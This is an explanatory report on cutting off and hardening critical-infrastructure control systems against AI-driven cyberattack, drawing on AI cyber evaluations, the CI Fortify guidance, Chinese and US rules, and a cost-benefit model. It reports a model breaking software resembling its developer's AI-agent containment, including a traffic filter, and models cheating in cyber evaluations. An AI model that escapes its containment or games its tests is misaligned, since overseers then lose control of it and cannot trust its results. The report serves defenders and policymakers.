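# Disconnection and hardening as a state's defense against AI-driven digital attack

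## How a remote attack reaches a country, and what AI changes

Disconnection defends a state against digital attack by cutting the network links that the attack would travel over. A government can disconnect the computers that run its power stations, waterworks and railways from every outside network. It can also close the national network to foreign traffic, arrange payments so that no foreign company has to handle them, and have staff run equipment by hand. Hardening makes whatever stays connected more difficult to break into, through measures such as repairing faulty software, tightening passwords and watching for intruders.

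All of this predates modern AI, but it has become more pressing because AI systems now carry out long stretches of an intrusion that used to take skilled people days. A state may also face a rival whose AI is better than its own. "Superior AI" here means AI that finds weaknesses and carries out intrusions faster, more cheaply and at larger scale than the defender's own people and AI can counter. A state facing such AI can't count on its own software to defeat the attacker's. It can limit what the attacker is able to reach and exploit, though this has drawbacks, and the question is how much of the attacker's advantage would remain.

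### What a remote attacker needs

A water utility serving a mid-sized city, for example, has office computers that handle email, bills and payroll. It also has operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. Operators manage that equipment from a control room through a supervisory control and data acquisition system, which Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) describes as software and hardware that connect directly to machinery and show live operating data. Many utilities connect their office and OT networks at some point, because managers want pump readings in their reports and engineers want to deal with faults at night without driving to the plant.

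An attacker on another continent who wants to cut off a city's water needs four things: a way in, control once inside, an effect on the target, and a way to tell whether the attack worked.

An attacker might get in through an employee's stolen password, a flaw in the software engineers use to log in from home, or a supplier's standing connection. Once inside, the attacker's software usually needs instructions, which the attacker sends over a connection called a remote control channel. Running such channels discreetly requires its own infrastructure. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), a survey from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists deniable networks for launching and commanding attacks among the assets of state attackers.

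To cut off a city's water, an intruder who can already read the utility's email still has to reach the pump controllers, work out which of them serves which part of the city, and make the equipment malfunction in a way that operators can't quickly fix. Anyone planning a military operation around the outage also has to confirm that it happened. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, a conference paper on AI in cyber warfare, treat precise damage assessment as a condition for any decisive use of cyber weapons.

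These needs can arise far apart in time. Bahrami and colleagues describe gaining access and causing an effect as distinct phases, each with its own dependencies, and a patient attacker gains access early. Gaining hidden access to a system before a crisis in order to use it later is called pre-positioning. It complicates every plan to disconnect, because disconnecting during a crisis doesn't remove software the attacker has already installed. Cutting the remote control channel leaves that software idle if it needs commands to act, but software with its own trigger, such as a date, will act anyway. The attacker must then have planned everything in advance and can't correct a mistake.

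### What each defense takes away

Isolating the utility's control systems is meant to block an intruder's way in. The strictest form is an air gap, the absence of any network connection, wired or wireless, between a system and less trusted networks. Physical separation is somewhat less strict. The two networks share no active equipment, such as switches, routers or servers, but their cables may run through the same duct. Administrative controls are cheaper. They separate networks through software settings on shared equipment, so someone who controls the equipment can undo the separation. If one switch carries both payroll and pump traffic, for example, an intruder who takes over the switch can change the settings that keep them apart. A data diode, hardware that lets data pass in only one direction, gives managers their pump readings without opening a path back to the pumps.

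Full isolation is the ability to disconnect a system and keep it working on its own. If a utility disconnects its pumps but they won't start without a licence check at the manufacturer's data centre, it has not isolated them. Isolation deprives an attacker of the remote way in, the remote control channel and most of what they could observe from inside the system. Laptops, memory sticks and spare parts that people bring in can still carry an attack.

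Closing the national network applies the same idea to a whole country. A government that controls the international gateways, where the country's networks exchange traffic with foreign ones, can shut them or let through only a whitelist of permitted sites or users. One decision then covers every waterworks in the country, including the badly run ones. But each waterworks is still on a network with the country's other machines, and an attacker who already controls some of those, or who has people in the country, needs the gateways much less. Closure also does little to hide a successful attack, because it is hard to keep a city's loss of water secret.

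Replacing foreign payment links with a domestic system mainly keeps a country's payments from depending on foreign companies. If the utility's customers pay with cards that a foreign company processes, an attack on that company, or an order from its own government, stops the payments without anyone touching a computer in the country. A domestic system also closes some connections between local banks and foreign computers, each of which is a possible way in for an attacker, but it does not protect the utility's pumps.

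Manual operation means that people on site run equipment without remote or automatic digital control. It concedes the most to an attacker but may be the hardest defense to defeat from a distance. Even if the attacker gets into the system, controls the communication channel and sends commands, a crew at a pumping station can still turn the valves. This can work even if nobody foresaw the attack, but it requires valves that can still be turned by hand and people who know which ones to turn.

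Lohn's survey lists nine arguments that defenders have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that attackers do. Two of the arguments for defenders are that they determine the digital terrain and that attackers must penetrate all defenses. Disconnection strengthens both advantages about as much as possible. But one of the arguments for attackers is that they need to succeed only once, and a pre-positioned attacker may already have done so.

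### What AI adds to the attack

For thirty years, wartime cyber operations mostly disappointed their planners. Bahrami and colleagues found battlefield effects in the record only where the attacker was already far stronger. Russia's strikes on Ukrainian communications and energy at the start of the 2022 invasion were limited in scale, and Ukraine recovered quickly. They attribute these limited results to human capacity: how fast analysts can study a target, how fast specialists can write a working attack, how many campaigns one team can run, and how soon it can rebuild its tools after using them.

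They argue that AI lifts each of these limits, and they propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. A blackout that engineers fix in six hours is a nuisance, but if a new attack lands every five hours, the damage never ends. The arithmetic is sound, but the claim that AI can keep up this pace against a country that is fighting back is a forecast, and one of the two lead authors works for Dreadnode, which builds AI agents for offensive use.

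The strongest evidence concerns the discovery of software flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of the company's newest model against widely used, well-protected software. Experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to contribute ideas. The model found several previously unknown flaws in a web browser and combined them into a working attack after 29 hours. Experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release, and the model needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that release. It also successfully attacked the core of an operating system within 12 hours.

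In both trials the model had the program's source code, its human-readable text, which an attacker would often lack for a pump controller. Keeping source code from attackers now protects devices less than it used to. On a benchmark that withholds the source code and includes firmware, the software built into devices, the model solved 99.2% of the problems when it had four tries at each, compared with 68.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

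In a smaller test in the same document, OpenAI gave the model 22 targets resembling the software that its own systems use to contain AI agents, including three filters for outgoing traffic. The model broke 10 of the 22, including one filter. Its predecessor broke one target and none of the filters. This matters for administrative controls because these systems are getting better at breaking barriers made of software.

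These are OpenAI's results for its own product, and it restricts the most dangerous uses in the version it sells. The system card also includes a more cautious outside assessment by Irregular, a security firm. The model solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, up from 34 for its predecessor. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and the model solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

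The price of an attack and the skill it requires are changing as well. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined "open-weight" systems, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, reports that the best of them performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. The models' built-in safeguards hardly interfered with the tests.

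A full attempt on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with either of two Claude models from Anthropic, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, an attempt on each of a thousand waterworks would cost between about $1,200 and $85,000, so the number of trained people no longer determines how many targets an attacker can attempt. The attempts at the low end would be much less capable, because the cheapest model was also clearly the weakest of the four on that network.

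These capabilities also help defenders. When AISI tested several models on its own live systems, they found and exploited critical flaws that nobody had noticed, which the institute has since fixed. In 2025, before the strongest of these models existed, Lohn concluded that cybersecurity is too varied for a single answer on whether AI favours offense or defense. But for a state whose rival has better models, the general balance matters less than the gap between the state and its rival.

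### The UK institute's simulated attacks

AISI measures narrow skills, such as finding and exploiting a single weakness, by the length of the tasks that models can complete, counted in the time a human expert would take. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that the length of task a model completes 80% of the time was doubling every eight months by the institute's November 2025 estimate, and every 4.7 months by its February 2026 estimate. Two models released in the spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then beat both trends. The tasks are nearly too easy to measure further progress, since only six would take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completes all six every time.

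An attack on a utility takes many steps in a row. To test whether a model can carry out such an attack, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses planted by experts. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four segments. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model can use up to 100 million tokens per run, tokens being the fragments of text that it reads and writes.

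AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported the first complete solution. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives newer figures, from a joint test with the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Model | Reported | Complete solutions | Average progress (of 32 steps) |
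|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | none | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | not given |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | July 2026 | none | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Most capable US models | July 2026 | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

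The last two rows are perhaps the closest thing to a public measurement of one state's AI advantage over a rival's. On a separate set of 41 known browser flaws, the strongest models ran their own code on the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. But the joint test was preliminary and covered only a handful of benchmarks, and the two institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to see their full ability.

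A water utility would care more about AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office-type part of the network before reaching the control systems, so the failure is little evidence of how well it could attack them. In May the newer version of the same model solved the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. AISI's list of publications to October 2026 shows no later result for it. The public evidence that AI can attack industrial controls on its own in a test of this kind is therefore three successful runs in one simulation. They show that it can be done there, but they are far too few to estimate a success rate for real plants.

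AISI lists ways in which the ranges are easier than real networks. Nobody defends them, they lack the usual defensive tools, and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. They are also built to contain a route to the final target. This matters most for judging disconnection, because an air gap is meant to remove any such route. A model's score on "The Last Ones" therefore doesn't measure what the model would do against a utility where no route exists.

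A seven-step range also hardly tests how an AI would handle unfamiliar equipment. A working water plant may have controllers from several makers and several decades, wired in ways that only the local staff remember. An attacker's AI would have to learn that layout from inside, and a wrong guess might do nothing or give the intrusion away.

Other features push the scores down. AISI expects that models would get further with a budget larger than 100 million tokens, which a state could afford. Cheating can raise the scores, however, and AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is a reason to treat any single score with some care.

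Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a review of the public evidence, reports a simpler objection from sceptics, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and no catastrophe followed its release. This is evidence against the more dramatic predictions. It is weaker evidence about war, because a state that has prepared a way into a rival's waterworks has good reason not to use it until it needs to.

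### The July 2026 attack on Taiwan

The best-documented recent case outside the laboratory is an intrusion into Taiwanese government agencies in July 2026, which Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed on 13 August. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that the ministry's monitoring unit detected the attacks in July and that a national institute began sending alerts on the 20th. The ministry said the attacks came from overseas but did not name a country. It said they combined conventional hacking with AI agents (programs that plan and carry out a series of actions) such as the open-source OpenClaw.

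Dream, an Israeli company, says it recovered the agents' entire working files. By its account in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), the agents mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 user accounts and took 2,500 personnel records over four days. Dream's word is the only evidence for these figures, because it declined to share its data with Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July*. Dream also sells security.

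Observers disagree about how autonomous the attack was. Kenny Huang, chairman of the Taiwan Network Information Center, called it the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government. The ministry, which investigated the attack, made a weaker claim, calling it "hybrid". Cris Thomas, a security researcher, pointed out to Reuters that a person still had to choose the target.

The energy claims deserve the most caution. The Financial Times, as relayed by Focus Taiwan, reported that the attackers moved on to the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. According to Reuters' summary of Dream's findings, the agents scanned the nuclear safety agency for vulnerabilities, which is far less than breaking in, let alone reaching a control system. The ministry and Dream describe attackers getting in, gaining control once inside and stealing data, but they describe no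 physical effect.

The ministry also said that AI agents exploit secondary systems, such as backup and test machines, to reach other systems. A utility that wants to disconnect its pumps from outside networks has to find those machines first, because a forgotten test server with a live connection would undo the air gap around everything else.

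## Isolating the control systems behind essential services

Finding machines like that forgotten test server is part of a procedure that Western cyber security agencies published in July 2026. *CI Fortify — Advice for isolating vital systems* sets out six steps by which a company that runs critical infrastructure (the "CI" of the title) can cut its control systems off from every other network and keep them working. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, wrote it with the American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and partners in other countries. The agencies note that even their "must" statements are best practice, not law, and refer operators to their own country's rules for binding requirements.

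### From a list of equipment to a tested plan

An operator starts by identifying the smallest set of systems that can deliver the service. At a waterworks this would probably include the pumps, the chlorine dosing equipment, the controllers for both and the control room, but not billing or the customer website. The operator then lists its critical customers, such as military sites and lifeline services, and uses their needs to calculate how many megawatts, or gallons a day, it must deliver. Engineers need this target to judge whether a plant running on half its equipment has passed a test.

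Some industries can prioritize customers more easily than others. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told reporters in May 2026 that energy utilities and transport systems can serve one customer ahead of another when capacity falls, but that the water sector isn't designed to work that way, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. A power company can cut off a shopping district and keep supplying a naval base, but a waterworks whose customers all draw on the same mains has much less choice, so the minimum set of systems it must keep running may be nearly all of them.

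Next, the operator groups machines by how critical they are and how exposed to attack, so that a pump controller doesn't share a network segment with a machine that suppliers log in to. Then it maps the connections, which is probably the most tedious step and the one where a mistake does the most harm. The operator records every link to office systems, suppliers, contractors, cloud services, the internet and other utilities, including emergency links that nobody normally uses. It also records where its traffic crosses somebody else's cable, radio or satellite network. Each entry needs an owner, a purpose and the length of time the plant can do without the link. Existing network drawings aren't enough. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) points out in *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* (2026) that an unsecured radio link inside a plant may be missing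 from every diagram and still form part of the network's edge.

The operator has to physically separate the networks before building isolation points, the places where staff can cut the vital systems off, because staff can't disconnect two networks while both depend on the same switch. The agencies also recommend isolation points inside the vital network, so that staff can confine an intruder to one part of the plant and remove them sooner.

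The last step is a written plan that cuts connections in stages as the threat grows. The agencies illustrate it with a fictitious electricity transmission company:

1. The company stops remote workers from reaching the control systems.
2. It stops staff on its own premises from reaching them remotely, for example from an office desk.
3. It cuts every connection between the control systems and its other systems.
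4. It cuts the less important connections to the control systems of its peers, such as other grid companies.
5. It isolates its vital systems completely.

The first two stages probably add little more than travel time. At the third, data stops flowing automatically to the business side, so people have to pass it on by telephone or on paper. The last stage is harder still for a grid company, because it loses its data links to neighbouring companies but remains connected to them by power lines. Its engineers then need another way to agree with those companies on how much power flows where. The agencies advise operators to work this out with their peers beforehand.

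They also want the operator to decide in advance what triggers each stage. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Critical Infrastructure Resilience and Escalated Threat Navigation (CIREN) initiative* (2026) adds that someone must already have the authority to isolate systems when a crisis begins. Otherwise an engineer who sees an alarm at night has to find a director willing to approve the disconnection while an AI-driven intrusion continues.

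A plan like this works only if the network has suitable places to cut. NCSC describes three strategies, depending on how well the network is built. On a "flat" network, where every machine can reach every other, staff's only option is to remove all external connections. On a well-divided one, they can revoke a single compromised supplier's access and leave the rest alone. If the plant also has hardware that enforces one-way traffic, it can keep sending out readings after staff cut every other connection. Spending on the network in peacetime therefore makes isolation less disruptive, so operators are more likely to use it early.

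The agencies recommend testing the isolation of all vital systems together, since a test of one system may miss what it needs from the others. They also advise keeping a paper copy of the plan. During isolation, staff check whether somebody has reconnected the plant by accident or an intruder has done so on purpose. They inspect the routing tables, which determine where network equipment sends traffic, and regularly try to reach the plant from outside.

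### Three months without outside help

The joint guidance mentions only "an extended period" of isolation. The Australian Signals Directorate's earlier *CI Fortify* (2025) asks operators to be able to isolate their vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services, but the directorate doesn't explain why it chose that figure. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security uses three months as an upper limit. CISA modelled its own version, released in May 2026, on the Australian one, and Cybersecurity Dive quotes it as calling for safe operation in isolation "for weeks to months".

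A plant can get through a weekend on full tanks and overtime, but over three months it needs fuel and chemical deliveries, spare parts and rested staff, which every other utility in the country needs at the same time. The Canadian agency notes that traditional continuity plans assume short disruptions, so most operators can't simply reuse their storm plans.

The agencies differ somewhat on when to start isolating systems. Canada reserves isolation for when all other defenses fail. The joint guidance favours cutting some connections early, as the threat worsens, because each cut leaves an attacker fewer routes. Starting early seems better against superior AI, because an operator that waits until its other defenses have failed may be isolating a system that the attacker already controls.

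Canada's agency names AI as one of its reasons for the programme, since AI can automate finding and exploiting weaknesses. The agency expects isolation to greatly reduce exposure to new remote attacks, impede the attacker's remote control channel and make "zero-day" flaws, which defenders don't yet know about, harder to exploit. The last effect matters most here, because a rival's AI might find many unknown flaws in a pump controller, but the attacker can't use them remotely if no outside data can reach the controller.

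Isolation does not remove an intruder who got in earlier. CISA tells operators to assume that in a conflict attackers will already have some access to their OT networks. Duncan Greatwood, chief executive of the security company Xage, told Infosecurity Magazine that attackers often move through trusted connections and stolen passwords well before any crisis response, so isolation alone is not enough. His company sells the kind of internal controls he recommends, but the Australian agency makes much the same point. It pairs the three-month target with a second requirement, the ability to rebuild vital systems completely from offline backups and spare equipment, partly because malicious software may activate before or after isolation.

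It is unclear how many operators could meet either target. In May 2026, CISA had begun only "the first couple of assessments" in a pilot phase, according to Andersen. The regional offices key to this work had lost staff to layoffs, retirements and forced relocations, though CISA had permission to hire 329 people across the agency.

### Four ways to separate networks

Operators can isolate a vital network in several ways, which differ greatly in how well they would withstand an attacker skilled at breaking software.

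| Means | How it works | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software settings | Shared switches and routers keep traffic apart by rule | A stopgap during building work | Whoever controls the equipment can change the rules |
| Encryption | An outside carrier moves traffic that it can't read or secretly alter | Sites spread over long distances | The carrier can fail, and so can the encrypting device |
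| Data diode | Hardware lets data pass in one direction only | Sending readings out of a plant | Nothing can come back by the same path, including replies |
| Physical separation | The networks share no active equipment | Single sites, and operators with their own cables | It costs more, and people still carry data in by hand |

The most common software setting for this is the virtual local area network, or VLAN. The switch labels each piece of traffic and keeps different labels apart, so one switch can carry several separate networks. Most equipment already supports VLANs, so they are inexpensive and quick to set up. But the agencies call such controls "minimally effective" in the joint guidance and accept them only as an interim measure. They are also wary of systems that configure a whole network from one place, because these add another layer of software between the operator and each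 device. An attacker who took over such a system might be able to undo the separation at many sites at once. OpenAI's newest model has already broken several software barriers in the company's tests, so a state that expects to face superior AI shouldn't rely on these settings for long.

Encryption suits power grids, pipelines and railways, which often can't run their own cable to every site. The agencies advise operators to treat any outside carrier as potentially hostile. Each site has a dedicated encrypting device that accepts nothing from the carrier except traffic in its encrypted tunnel, and only staff inside the vital network can change its settings. Operators shouldn't rely on the encryption built into the controllers. They also shouldn't rely on multiprotocol label switching, which carriers use to steer traffic through their networks with labels, because it gives no assurance that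 customers' traffic stays separate.

Good encryption keeps an attacker from reading or forging commands, but it can't keep the line working. An operator that runs 300 substations over a carrier's network would lose contact with all of them if someone brought that network down. The encrypting device can also still be reached from outside, so an AI that couldn't break the cipher could look for flaws in the software that applies it. This is one reason the agencies want operators to keep these devices up to date.

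A data diode removes that opportunity in one direction. In a typical design, a fibre-optic cable has a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, with no fibre running back. An attacker who takes over the computers on the receiving side still can't send anything to the plant, because changing the settings can't create a return path. However, much network software waits for a reply before it continues. The agencies warn that a badly deployed diode can harm operations by dropping these "handshakes", so engineers usually put software on each side that works without them.

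Diodes are most useful during isolation. NCSC suggests keeping them running so that people outside can still see a plant's readings and logs, which may matter a great deal to whoever balances a national grid. It also recommends extra checks that the readings fall within the expected range. An intruder already inside the plant could falsify the readings. In principle, the intruder's software could also hide messages in the outgoing data, letting an attacker who controls the receiving computer learn whether the sabotage had worked. But the software could not receive new instructions through the diode.

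Physical separation is the strictest form of isolation. It also means that nobody can control the plant's backup generators or emergency batteries from the office network, since an attacker could otherwise use that access to cut power to the isolated controllers. Operators with their own cables can reserve a pair of fibres for the vital network, or a single wavelength of light within a fibre. In its bulletin on the guidance, CISA (2026) called physical isolation "the most risk-effective solution". However, staff then have to move data on memory sticks, which can carry an infection across the gap.

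Not every service can go this far. The Australian Signals Directorate's web edition of the guidance distinguishes industrial sites, which should physically separate and isolate their systems, from distributed networks, which may need encrypted carrier links, and from services that people use online. Online services can't operate without an internet connection, so their operators have to strengthen the network boundary and prepare to rebuild quickly.

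### What stops working inside an isolated plant

Even if an operator cuts every link in the right place, the plant can stop working, because control systems often rely on services that run in the office network or beyond it. The joint guidance lists the usual ones, including time signals, login servers, security certificates, shared storage and backups.

Time signals are perhaps the easiest dependency to overlook. Machines in a plant often take the time from a company server or the internet, and when the signal stops, their clocks drift apart. At first this mainly affects the logs, since engineers can no longer tell which of two alarms came first. But some protective systems on power lines compare measurements taken at the same instant at both ends of the line, and if the clocks differ enough, a healthy line can look faulty.

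Logins can fail suddenly when staff disconnect control systems from the office network. Many companies check passwords against one central directory, such as Microsoft's Active Directory, and the server that holds it may be on the office network. A working control console may then reject an operator's password. Office servers often also assign network addresses and match them to machine names, so controllers that restart after the disconnection may be unable to find each other.

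Storage can fail even faster. To save money, companies run several "virtual" computers on one physical machine and keep their data on a shared set of disks. If the control room's server is one of these and its disks are on the office side, it may stop within seconds of the cut. But a security certificate keeps working until it expires, which could be weeks later, so a plant might pass an afternoon's isolation test and fail in the fifth week of a real isolation. Testing all the vital systems together, as the agencies recommend, doesn't solve this problem, so the operator also has to check every expiry date or run much longer tests.

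The remedy is to give the vital network its own clock, login server, storage and backups. This costs money and adds machines to maintain, and operators still depend on people outside. A briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), advises operators to plan for losing vendor support, remote monitoring, cloud tools and the business network all at once. CISA has asked equipment makers to remove barriers to isolation in their products, and NCSC suggests that operators check their contracts, since a supplier who normally helps remotely may have to send someone to the site.

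The 2021 Colonial Pipeline incident shows how this dependence can disrupt an essential service. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, the company shut down 8,850 kilometres of fuel pipeline as a precaution after a breach of its office systems, and the US East Coast had fuel shortages for a week. Full isolation means being able to keep the pipeline running while the office network is down.

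### Isolation by law in China and the United States

While CI Fortify prepares operators to separate further in a crisis, China requires its power companies to keep their control systems separate all the time. The current rules, *电力监控系统安全防护规定* (2024), or Provisions on the Security Protection of Power Monitoring Systems, took effect on 1 January 2025 and replaced a 2014 order. They cover power stations, substations and dispatch centres, as well as newer parts of the power system such as battery storage, small-scale generation and "virtual power plants", which coordinate many small sources as if they were one.

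The provisions sort each company's systems into four zones. Zone I holds systems that monitor and control physical equipment in real time. Zone II holds systems that work closely with Zone I and strongly affect supply but don't control equipment directly. Zone III is for operational command and analysis, and Zone IV is for everything else. The first two zones form the production control area, which must use a dedicated network with its own equipment and channels, physically isolated from the company's other networks and from public networks.

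Companies must install special one-way isolation devices, which resemble data diodes, at the boundary between the production control area and the other two zones. Weaker barriers such as firewalls are enough between Zones I and II, and between III and IV. Traffic between a plant's control network and the wider dedicated network must pass through encryption and authentication equipment. The provisions also ban products with wireless functions from the production control area.

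This design is stronger than VLANs on shared switches, but it has openings. A solar farm or a remote switch may have no dedicated line, so the provisions allow equipment to communicate over public or wireless networks through a separate "secure access zone", which has a one-way device on its inner side. The article on one-way devices doesn't specify which way the data must flow. Two devices facing opposite directions would let data travel both ways, and the protection would then depend on how well they inspected incoming data.

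The grid's special security products must also follow a single technical approach, and companies may buy only models that have passed tests organized by a committee under the national dispatch centre. This keeps bad products out, but if a rival's AI found a flaw in one approved device, many sites might have the same flaw. The provisions require secrecy about key technologies and known weaknesses, but secrecy helps less now that AI can find flaws without seeing the source code.

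A company that refuses to correct a failure in its technical defenses, or whose failure causes harm, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 1 million yuan if critical information infrastructure is involved. These fines are small for a power company, and the power to disconnect a plant has more force. If a dispatch centre finds a serious risk during an inspection, it can cut the plant's data links or even disconnect its power equipment from the grid. The provisions set out what China requires of its grid, but they don't show how well thousands of plants comply.

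The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued its cyber security rule for nuclear power plants, 10 CFR 73.54, in March 2009, and plants then operating had until 23 November of that year to submit their plans. Open Security Architecture's summary says the rule covers digital equipment associated with safety, security and emergency preparedness. The rule sets the result operators must achieve, which is to protect this equipment against attacks up to and including the "design basis threat", the attacker that the NRC requires a plant to withstand. An accompanying NRC guide describes a security architecture with five levels.

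In 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, petitioned the NRC to narrow the rule to digital assets that could directly cause damage to the reactor core or sabotage of spent fuel. The NRC denied the request, according to its notice on *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks*. The broader scope makes sense against an attacker who moves from minor systems to important ones, as the AI agents in Taiwan reportedly did.

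When AI is improving fast, a definition of protection based on the attacker can go out of date. A plant may meet a threat description written before AI could chain several unknown flaws together and still be vulnerable to an attacker with that ability. The Chinese approach is less exposed to this problem at boundaries where hardware enforces the separation, but equally exposed where it relies on firewalls.

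### Deciding when to cut the links

Outside such permanent arrangements, someone has to decide when to isolate systems. This requires comparing the daily cost of isolation with the loss it is expected to prevent. Suppose that isolating a country's power and water systems costs 2 million a day in extra staff, lost trade and less efficient running, and that a successful attack would cost 600 million. Suppose also that isolation cuts the chance of a successful attack by 60%. These figures are invented, but the method works with any others.

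Let *p* be the chance of a successful attack on a given day if the systems stay connected. Isolation then prevents an expected loss of 0.6 × 600 million × *p*, or 360 million × *p*, per day. It pays when this is more than 2 million:

*p* > 2 / (0.6 × 600) ≈ 0.56%

A 0.56% daily chance of a crippling attack adds up to about 15% over 30 days. A government that saw a risk that high would be right to isolate its control systems.

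Now suppose that the attacker already has hidden access, so isolation cuts the chance of a successful attack by only 20%. The threshold triples to 2 / (0.2 × 600), or about 1.7% a day, which comes to roughly 40% over a month. Ninety days of isolation would cost 180 million. If the government expected at most one attack in that time, isolation could save at most 120 million, so it wouldn't pay even if the attack were certain. The government should then look for the intruder, prepare to rebuild, and save isolation for a shorter period of danger.

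The same arithmetic supports a graduated plan, in which an operator takes the cheap step at a much lower level of risk than the expensive ones. If blocking remote workers costs only 100,000 a day and cuts the chance of a successful attack by 15%, it is worthwhile when that chance exceeds about 0.11% a day. The remaining stages would cost another 1.9 million a day and increase the reduction by 45 percentage points, to 60%, so they are worthwhile only when the chance exceeds about 0.70% a day.

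Isolation can also be worth its cost when most warnings are false. Suppose each warning leads to ten days of full isolation, at a cost of 20 million, and a real warning means an attack that would otherwise succeed. Isolation then pays if at least one warning in 18 is real with a 60% reduction, or one in six with a 20% reduction.

The weak point of the calculation is *p*, which nobody can observe. The attacker chooses the day, perhaps partly by watching the defender. A rival that sees a country starting to isolate could trigger its hidden software before the links close. Superior AI makes *p* larger and also harder to estimate, because past attacks happened when skilled people were scarce.

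The utility bears most of the daily cost of isolation, while a blackout mostly hurts its customers. If only a tenth of the 600 million fell on the utility, its own threshold would be about 5.6% a day, ten times the threshold for the country. Voluntary guidance does not close this gap, but a government can, either by paying for isolation or by making the decision itself, as China's dispatch centres can when they find a serious risk.

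### Limiting the damage an attack can do

Micah Steffenson manages research on cyber-enabled sabotage at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, he argues that defenders can no longer assume their skill will keep them ahead of attackers, now that an AI model has found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and browser. But he doesn't want to disconnect systems "wholesale". His laboratory promotes consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering, in which engineers identify the functions that can't be allowed to fail, trace exactly how the equipment delivers them, and redesign it so that no digital command can cause the worst failures.

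Simple mechanical devices can provide part of this protection. A spring-loaded relief valve on a water main opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the pump controller is doing. A mechanical overspeed trip shuts off the steam to a turbine that spins too fast. An attacker who took over every computer in the plant still couldn't override these devices. Digital safety systems don't give the same assurance, because an attacker can try to compromise them too. In 2017, according to the Australian Signals Directorate, the attackers behind the Triton malware targeted the systems that protect human life at a Saudi petrochemical plant.

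Steffenson also argues that redesign is becoming more economically competitive, because it is a one-time investment while monitoring, analysts and incident response cost more every year. He gives no figures, but the argument is plausible for a new plant. It is less so for refitting thousands of old ones.

Supporters of isolation can reply that limiting damage doesn't keep a service going. The relief valve saves the main from bursting, but it doesn't get water to the hospital if the attacker has stopped the pumps. CI Fortify sets its targets in megawatts and gallons for this reason. Engineers also can only design out failures they have thought of, and an AI that explores a plant's controls might find a harmful combination of commands that nobody had considered. Isolation would stop an attacker from sending that combination remotely because it blocks all remote commands.

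Steffenson's objection to wholesale disconnection also applies only partly to CI Fortify, which asks operators to isolate their vital systems temporarily and leaves the rest of the company online. An operator can combine isolation, which lowers the chance of a successful attack, with relief valves, mechanical trips and similar changes that limit the damage. If those changes cut the loss from a successful attack from 600 million to 150 million, full isolation, with its 60% reduction, would be worth its cost only when the daily chance of such an attack exceeded about 2.2%. The operator could then stay connected through more of a crisis. The mechanical devices would also still work against an intruder who had been inside the plant for a year, the case in which isolation helps least.

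## How attackers have crossed air gaps

Investigators have published enough about some past intrusions into isolated systems to explain how they happened. The fullest analyses concern Stuxnet, a program designed to sabotage the uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Ralph Langner, a consultant on the security of industrial controls, analysed both the software and the plant it attacked. He recounts in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that senior officials later boasted of the operation to a *New York Times* reporter.

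### Stuxnet at Natanz

Iran's Natanz plant enriched uranium in thousands of centrifuges, tubes that spin at about 63,000 revolutions a minute. The centrifuges were arranged in groups of 164, called cascades. The Siemens controllers that ran their valves and motors had no internet connection. But engineers programmed such controllers from ordinary Windows computers, often laptops plugged in on site, and an attacker could reach those computers.

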